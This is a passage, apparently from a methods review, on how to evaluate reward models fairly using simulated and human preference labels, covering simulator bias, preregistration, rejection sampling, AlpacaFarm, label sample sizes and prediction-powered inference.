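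We can locate the problem by separating the pairs on which the generators agree from those on which they disagree. Let a be the new method's lead on the agreed pairs, and let d be its lead on the disputed pairs when generator 1 supplies the labels. Switching to generator 2 reverses every disputed label and so changes d to −d. For the reward models trained on generator 1,

0.8a + 0.2d = 6 and 0.8a − 0.2d = 0

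The solution is a = 3.75 and d = 15. The new method's lead is four times as large on the disputed pairs, where it is better at predicting choices that only generator 1 makes.

Much of the new method's lead comes from learning the quirks of whichever generator it was trained on. When the reward models are trained on generator 2, the same calculation gives the new method a 10-point lead over the plain method in predicting generator 2's labels on the same disputed pairs. The lead under generator 1 therefore can't be explained just by generator 1 being right on those pairs and the new method being better at recognizing good answers.

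The 3.75-point lead on the agreed pairs may still be a real improvement. If the new method had led by 3.6 points with generator 1's training labels and generator 2's test labels, a and d would both be 6, and there would be no sign that it had learned patterns specific to generator 1.

### Choosing the simulator before seeing the results

These variations give researchers more results to choose from. Suppose two methods are equally good, and a researcher compares them under eight label generators. If the measured leads are independent and each has a standard error of 1.5 points, the new method's largest lead will average about 2.1 points. Publishing only that result would make the new method look better than the other.

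Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) demonstrated this in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies* with a method they made up, called AINET. It modifies the elastic net, a standard regression method that shrinks the influence of weak predictors, by using a random forest's estimates of each predictor's importance. They saw no reason for this to help on the data they planned to simulate. They registered a protocol with 128 settings before running the study. As expected, AINET did almost exactly as well as the elastic net and no better than ordinary logistic regression.

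They then made AINET look better in three steps. First, they changed the simulator so that only a few predictors mattered and one had a nonlinear effect, and AINET began to beat logistic regression in some settings. Second, they dropped the elastic net from the comparison because AINET still had little or no advantage over it. Third, they reported only the settings with few events per predictor, where AINET looked best. They could offer a plausible justification for each step, such as the need to keep a paper short. But dropping the elastic net removed the most informative baseline, because AINET differs from it only in the feature that was supposed to be new.

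Pawel and colleagues recommend preregistering a protocol that names the simulator, the competing methods and the measure of success. Researchers can change the protocol later if they record when and why. They can also hide the methods' names during analysis, so that they decide how to handle failed runs or outliers without knowing which method benefits. For a reward model benchmark, the protocol would also need to fix the label generators, the wording of their instructions and the reward formulas, since changing any of these can change which method performs best.

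A protocol protects a simulation less than it protects a clinical trial. Nobody can secretly run a large trial twice, but a researcher can run a simulation until it gives the desired result and then register that version. Pawel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that the effect of protocols on simulation studies is unknown.

It is harder to cheat, even unintentionally, when one team builds the simulator and another supplies the methods, as in the Atlantic Causal Inference Competitions. The team building the simulator then has no incentive to favour a particular method, but it can still do so by accident, as the 2016 organizers did with the count variables.

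*Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2025) proposes making this separation permanent. Researchers with a new method would run it on an existing public collection of simulators, and researchers with a new simulator would run all the existing methods on it. The paper's prototype uses four sets of simulators from earlier studies to test methods that correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results.

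The prototype also shows how hard it is to be neutral. Bartoš helped to develop RoBMA, one of the methods under comparison. The authors disclose this and point out that other people designed all the simulators, but they added some measures of success themselves. One of these compares how often a method detects real effects with how often it detects effects that don't exist, and only RoBMA did well on it. The measure is sensible and the result may be correct, but in a fully neutral study somebody else would also have chosen the measures. Bartoš and colleagues accept that their conclusions depend on the scenarios in the collection.

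### Simulators that share an error

Researchers often treat agreement between language models as validation. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) had human preferences for its datasets but no human scores, so it compared the scores from open models with those from GPT-4, a large Llama model and an existing reward model, and found strong correlations. *RE-PO* (2025), which proposes a training method for data from unreliable raters, repeats one evaluation with a second language model as judge and finds that the gains hold. Both checks could miss a preference that the models share.

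There is some evidence that models from different families correct one another. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a small Qwen model learned mathematics from one of three rewards. Its accuracy on a standard test rose by 5.5 points when the reward came from the correct answers, 4.5 points when it came from the consensus of three models from other families, and only 1.5 points when it came from the model's own most common answer. This result may not carry over to labelling pairs, because models that make different mistakes in mathematics seldom reach the same wrong answer, whereas two generators that are wrong about the same pair always choose the same label, because a pair has only two possible labels.

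A program that runs code or checks a final number would be a more independent generator than another language model. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers, such as those in mathematics. But most preferences about tone, helpfulness or harm cannot be checked this way, and these are often what developers train a reward model to learn.

More agreement between generators can mean weaker evidence. Suppose two generators are each right on 75% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they agree on only 62.5% of the pairs, but 90% of the labels they agree on are correct. If they share most of their errors, they might agree on 90% of the pairs, but only 78% of those labels would be correct. A researcher without human labels would probably find the second case more reassuring.

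## Checking simulated results against human judgements

Researchers can fill in a missing preference label with a real one, which they can't do with a patient's missing outcome. If one person has compared two responses for helpfulness, another person can compare the same two for harmlessness.

The new label stands in for the one the first rater would have given, so the researcher has to assume that raters are interchangeable, though not that they agree with each other. If the researcher assigns raters to objectives at random, differences in taste and care average out, as differences between patients do in a randomized trial. The labels then show how this group of raters tends to judge under each objective, but not what any one person would have said. Asking the same person twice would come closer to showing this, although the first judgement might influence the second.

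The choice of raters matters if the people who write certain prompts also have unusual preferences, like the medical experts in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's chatbot example. If members of the public relabel the experts' pairs, the new labels reflect the public's preferences, which are little use to a developer who wants to please the experts. Before recruiting raters, the researcher therefore has to decide whose preferences the reward model should predict.

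### Creating confounding from randomized data

To test robustness, researchers also need training data in which the objective is correlated with the type of prompt. Causal inference researchers can create this kind of confounding by leaving out some of the real outcomes, without inventing any.

Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen (2020) describe two procedures in *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods*. The first requires data with every potential outcome for each unit, like the database timings in the earlier study by Gentzel and colleagues. The researcher picks a treatment for each unit at random, with a probability that depends on a covariate, and keeps only the outcome recorded under that treatment. The second procedure uses an ordinary randomized trial, which has one outcome per person. The researcher picks a treatment for each person in the same way, but keeps the person's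 record only if they received that treatment in the trial. If the trial treated half its participants, this discards about half the records, regardless of how strong the confounding is.

Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen ran seven methods of estimating causal effects on 37 datasets. The methods performed much alike on data from trials, software systems and scientific simulators, where the outcomes are real and the full dataset gives an unbiased estimate of the effect to compare methods against. They differed far more on ten datasets that combined real covariates with synthetic outcomes, some of them from the 2016 competition. The methods still performed much alike when the researchers made the confounding in the trial data depend on two covariates instead of one, which is evidence against the explanation that the confounding was too simple to separate them. Some of the differences found on semi-synthetic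 benchmarks may therefore come from the formulas used to generate the outcomes.

The second procedure can go wrong when the trial's groups differ in size. Keith, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation*, proved that it can change the mix of people in the sample, so that even unlimited data would not recover the trial's average effect. Their alternative, RCT rejection sampling, keeps a person with treatment t and characteristics c with probability

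P\*(t | c) / (M × P(t))

Here P\*(t | c) is the chance the researcher wants people with characteristics c to have of receiving treatment t, P(t) is the share of people in the trial who received t, and M is the largest value of P\*(t | c)/P(t).

Suppose a trial gave a drug to 30% of 2,000 patients, half of them severely ill. A researcher wants data in which 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones received the drug. The table shows how many records each procedure would keep on average.

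| Patients | In the trial | Kept by the second procedure | Kept by rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 300 | 240 | 300 |
| Severe, untreated | 700 | 140 | 75 |
| Mild, treated | 300 | 60 | 75 |
| Mild, untreated | 700 | 560 | 300 |

Rejection sampling keeps 375 severe and 375 mild cases, the same mix as in the trial. The older procedure keeps 380 severe and 620 mild cases. If the drug's effect is 10 points in severe cases and 2 in mild ones, the average effect is 6 in the trial but about 5 in the older procedure's sample. A method that estimated both effects perfectly would therefore appear to be off by about 1 point. In a simulation by Keith and colleagues with 30% treated, the average error was 0.222 with the older procedure and 0.009 with rejection sampling. With half treated, both errors were below 0.01.

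The two main conditions for rejection sampling are that P\*(t | c) lies strictly between 0 and 1, so that overlap holds, and that the covariate is related to the outcome, because otherwise it can't confound the effect. The sample must also be large enough to distinguish the confounding from chance. Keith and colleagues tried the method on an experiment in which a search engine for scientific papers swapped the order of two buttons. Among 4,379 users looking at physics or medicine papers, ignoring the confounding gave an average error of 21% of the true effect, and adjusting for exactly the right covariate still gave 12%. The gap between those errors is too small for the benchmark to rank good methods, though it can expose bad ones, such as a linear regression with an error of 146%.

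### Having people label every pair

For reward models, researchers can use the first procedure, because people can supply every potential label. The HH-RLHF experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness would then go as follows:

1. Collect pairs of responses to both ordinary and provocative prompts, and set some pairs aside for testing.
2. Have people label every pair for helpfulness and for harmlessness, assigning raters to objectives at random and letting them record ties.
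3. For each training pair, reveal only one of the two labels. With probability ρ, reveal the one for the objective the prompt was written for.
4. Train every method on the same pairs at several values of ρ.
5. Test every reward model on both labels of the test pairs.

Changing ρ changes which human judgements a reward model learns from, but doesn't create new ones. People label everything and the test labels stay the same at every ρ, so a change of labeller can't explain a fall in accuracy, though it could in the original experiment.

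The double labels also show how often the two objectives conflict. If people choose the same response under both objectives for 90% of ordinary requests, hiding one of the labels makes little difference on those requests, so the researcher should not expect confounding to do much harm there.

A researcher who can afford only one label per pair can choose the objective for each pair at random, which makes the dataset a randomized trial. With equal numbers under each objective and ρ = 0.8, rejection sampling keeps all the consistent pairs and a quarter of the inconsistent ones, or 62.5% of the data. Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen point out that the discarded records can serve as test data. This works well for reward models because the discarded pairs in this example are all inconsistent and have human labels.

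### AlpacaFarm

Researchers can also test a simulator by running a whole comparison twice, once with simulated preferences and once with human ones. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) did this for methods of training language models. They started with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on example answers. They then collected two sets of preferences between its responses to 10,000 instructions, one from crowdworkers and one from 13 simulated raters, which were language models with different prompts.

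They trained models on each set and measured how often raters preferred the models' responses to those of OpenAI's Davinci003. Simulated raters judged the models trained in simulation, and crowdworkers judged the models trained on human labels. In the table, PPO is a reinforcement learning method that trains a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. Expert iteration trains the language model on responses that a reward model selects, and Binary FeedME trains it directly on the preferred responses.

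| System | Win rate, simulated | Win rate, human |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 responses | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| 52,000 example answers, no preferences | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| 10,000 example answers, no preferences | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.94. Adding systems such as GPT-4 and ChatGPT raises it to 0.98, but Dubois and colleagues did not train those systems, so they test only the simulated judges. Only four of the six systems in the table learned from preferences. Their order is the same in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24. However, the human win rates of the best and worst of these four differ by 17 points, and two reward models that differ by three points are much harder to rank.

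Simulated and human results agree less well on the sizes of the gaps between methods. PPO's win rate was higher than best-of-n sampling's by 1.8 points in simulation and by 4.4 points with human judges, although each win rate has a standard error of nearly 2 points. AlpacaFarm is therefore good evidence that simulation can rank these methods, but weak evidence that it can measure how much they differ. It also compares ways of using a reward model rather than different reward models, so its success doesn't show that simulated labels can rank reward models by robustness.

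For anyone designing a simulator, the most useful result is that GPT-4's labels were much less noisy than people's. A single human label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4's repeated labels. Yet a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers about as often (65%) as another crowdworker did (66%).

Dubois and colleagues found that with human labels, the win rate rose and then fell as they optimized harder against the reward model. With GPT-4's labels, the win rate never fell, and best-of-1,024 sampling looked much better than PPO, which it did not with human labels. They reproduced the fall by using all 13 simulated raters and reversing a random 25% of the training labels. Label noise alone seemed to produce some of the fall. A simulator's labels can therefore match human labels as often as people's labels match each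 other and still not reproduce the failure under study.

The noisier labels were worse for training a model for people to use. PPO with GPT-4's labels reached a human win rate of 50%, while PPO with the noisy simulated labels reached 43%, slightly below the 44% of the model it started from. A developer who wants good labels may therefore need a different generator from a researcher who wants realistic ones.

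More recent projects also combine human and generated labels, though mostly for training. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) had human and Gemini labels for the same 155,577 pairs from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They used a small trusted dataset to learn how much weight to give each training example, and tested the reward models on separate trusted data. Training on a weighted mixture of human and Gemini labels worked better than training on either source alone. Labels can therefore be useful for training even if they would make a poor test. A dataset like this would also let researchers check directly whether human and generated labels rank the same reward models in the same order.

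Human test labels lose some of their value if researchers keep consulting them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes training reward models on labels from language models and choosing the version that was most accurate on human-verified labels. The team then looked for new training pairs that resembled the verified pairs the reward model had got wrong. This is a sensible way to improve a reward model, but the model's accuracy on those labels will overstate its accuracy on new ones. A claim about how reward models rank needs human labels that nobody has used to choose the data, the settings or the version of the model.

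### How many human labels a comparison needs

Suppose reward models A and B choose different responses on 20% of pairs, and A is 3 points more accurate. Then A alone is right on 11.5% of pairs and B alone on 8.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20 / 0.03² ≈ 1,700 pairs

The value 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting the difference, and 0.20 is roughly the variance of the difference on a single pair. Halving the difference to 1.5 points would quadruple the number of pairs needed.

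The researcher does not need a human label for every pair. Where reward models A and B choose the same response, they are both right or both wrong, so the label can't affect the difference in their accuracy. Labelling only the 350 or so pairs on which they disagree gives the same estimate of A's lead. The other labels are needed only to measure each model's accuracy. Dubois and colleagues paid $3,000 for 10,000 pairs in 2023, and at that price 350 labels would cost about $105.

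Three complications raise the number of pairs needed. The first is noise in the labels. If each label is right 75.5% of the time, as in the earlier calculation for HH-RLHF, a true lead of 3 points shrinks to a measured lead of about 1.5, and the test needs around 6,700 pairs, including 1,340 disputed pairs that people must label. Taking the majority of three raters cuts the number of disputed pairs to about 710 but requires 2,140 labels in total. Collecting one label each on more pairs therefore takes fewer labels, as long as more pairs are available.

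Showing that A's lead grows with confounding also takes more labels. If the errors in the two leads are independent, a researcher needs about 3,500 test pairs and up to 1,400 human labels to detect 3 points of growth between ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, before allowing for noise.

Finally, these figures cover only the random variation in which test pairs are chosen. If a training method produces noticeably different reward models from one random seed to the next, the researcher needs more training runs, which extra labels cannot replace.

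### Correcting generated labels with a human sample

Researchers with many generated labels and a few human ones can use the human labels to estimate how far off the generated ones are. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023.

For each pair, let D be 1 if only A matches the human label, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. A's lead is the average of D. Let D̃ be the same quantity for the generated label. If n randomly chosen pairs have both kinds of label and another N pairs have only generated ones, the corrected lead is

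(average of D̃ over the N pairs) + (average of D − D̃ over the n pairs)

For example, reward model A might lead another model by 6 points on 10,000 pairs with generated labels. On another 500 pairs, it leads by 5 points on generated labels and 3 on human ones, so the generated labels inflate its lead by 2 points. The corrected lead is 6 + (3 − 5) = 4 points. This estimate is correct on average even if the generated labels are biased towards A, provided the 500 pairs come from the same population as the others.

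With a poor generator, however, the correction can add more noise than the extra pairs remove. A tuned version, known as PPI++, therefore gives the generated labels a weight λ:

(average of D over the n pairs) + λ × (average of D̃ over the N pairs − average of D̃ over the n pairs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the formula above, and setting λ = 0 removes the generated labels from it. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives 3 + 0.5 × (6 − 5) = 3.5 points. The best λ depends on how strongly D and D̃ are correlated.

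Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much labelling this can save when the aim is to measure one model's score. If r is the correlation between the model's human-labelled and judge-labelled results, then even with unlimited judgements from a language model, the human labels are worth at most

1 / (1 − r²)

times their number. They then proved that r² is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case the best possible correction is worth no more than doubling the human labels. The proof covers unbiased methods that sample examples uniformly, and it assumes that each result is simply right or wrong.

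GPT-3.5's 63% agreement with the human HH-RLHF labels meets this condition for Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model, which was 68.2% accurate on helpfulness. The actual reduction in human labels needed could be far below the limit. If GPT-3.5's errors were independent of that reward model's, r² would be about 0.06, and 1,000 human labels would be equivalent to about 1,060.

High agreement with the ground truth doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed either. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge approves 90% of its answers at random. The judge's verdicts are correct for 82% of answers, but they contain no information about which answers are right. In experiments by Dorner and colleagues on a knowledge test and a chatbot benchmark, judges could reduce the number of labels needed by less than half, except when strong models judged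 a much weaker one.

Their factor-of-two limit does not apply directly to one reward model's lead over another. For a small lead, the correlation between D and D̃ is about 2s − 1, where s is the generator's agreement with people on the disputed pairs. The table applies the same formula to the 350 human labels in the earlier example, assuming unlimited generated labels.

| Agreement on disputed pairs | Each human label is worth | Human labels needed |
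|---|---|---|
| 63% | 1.07 | 330 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 260 |
| 90% | 2.78 | 130 |

The saving exceeds a factor of two only when agreement is above about 85%. Disputed pairs are probably harder than average, so a generator's overall agreement rate will tend to make the saving look larger than it is.

Studies with human preferences have found small gains from adding model judgements to human labels. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) estimates how often people prefer each model's responses on a public dataset. With 100 human labels, adding model scores adjusted to match human choices reduced the squared error by only 2.4%. Adding the raw scores without tuning their weight made the squared error more than 300 times larger. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) also reports that PPI++ gave only a marginal gain because the language model's preferences were weakly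 correlated with people's. The paper's own method did better by first predicting which comparisons the language model was likely to judge as people would.

A correction estimated for one model may not suit another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies language-model judges that grade answers as right or wrong. It measures a judge's quality by J, the share of right answers the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1 and a random one has a J of 0. On biology questions, one judge's J was 0.18 for a Gemma model's answers and 0.53 for a Qwen model's.

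Researchers could save labels by estimating J for one model and using it to correct both models' scores, but in Fiedler's case study a shared correction like this ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence. The same could happen with reward models if one shares more of the generator's errors than the other. The correction based on D avoids this problem because it uses both reward models' choices on the same human-labelled pairs.

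If researchers use early results to decide which models people should compare next, the standard formulas may no longer hold. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version of them for that case.

Some researchers try to correct an LLM judge for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, without using human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that the judge's decisions alone can't show how much of that preference is bias and how much reflects better answers, so the correction depends on an assumption. Researchers can test that assumption with a few trusted labels. Among the 15 judges in the paper, the length bias was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones, so correcting them all the same way would have introduced errors.

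### Whether people prefer the results

Even perfect agreement with human labels would not show whether a reward model is better in use, because the model could do better on inconsistent pairs without improving any of the responses users see.

The most direct test is to train language models with different reward models and have people compare the results. Frick, Li and colleagues ran such a test on a large crowdsourcing platform in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which includes training with PPO. Repeating the full test for every reward model would be too expensive, so they used the results to find which cheaper measures predict human preferences for the trained models.

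Accuracy on a benchmark does not reliably predict how well a reward model will train a language model. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), researchers trained language models with 17 reward models. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between responses. Their accuracy correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.38) with the performance of the language models they were used to train, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for a score that also checked the reasons.

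The correlation in *R-Align* may be weak partly because the reward models were so similar. On one of the three benchmarks, their accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, which leaves little variation to predict from. Accuracy might still separate a good reward model from a bad one. But robustness studies often report gains of just a few points, and differences of that size predicted little in *R-Align*.

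The right reward model also depends on the language model it will train. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on its benchmark correlated well with the results of best-of-n sampling. But PPO results could be much worse if the reward model and the language model came from different lineages, even if the reward model scored highly. A fair test of two methods for training reward models should therefore build both reward models on the same base model and use them with the same language model.

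Researchers who can't afford human raters often have a language model assess the results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for relying on generic judgements of this kind. The language model may also make the same mistakes as the reward model.

Researchers can also collect human judgements using best-of-n sampling, which takes less compute because it requires no further training. To compare Adversarial with Multihead, a researcher could have one language model write 16 responses to each new prompt, then find the response each reward model scores highest. When the two responses differ, people would see them in random order and choose the better one. If people prefer Adversarial's response 55% of the time, about 780 comparisons would be enough to detect that preference with the same power as before. The researcher should include both ordinary and provocative prompts,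 and tell raters which objective to apply.

The test should also cover several values of n, because a flaw that hardly matters at n = 2 can do more harm as n grows. If Adversarial is more robust, people's approval of its picks should rise for longer, or fall more slowly, than their approval of Multihead's picks.
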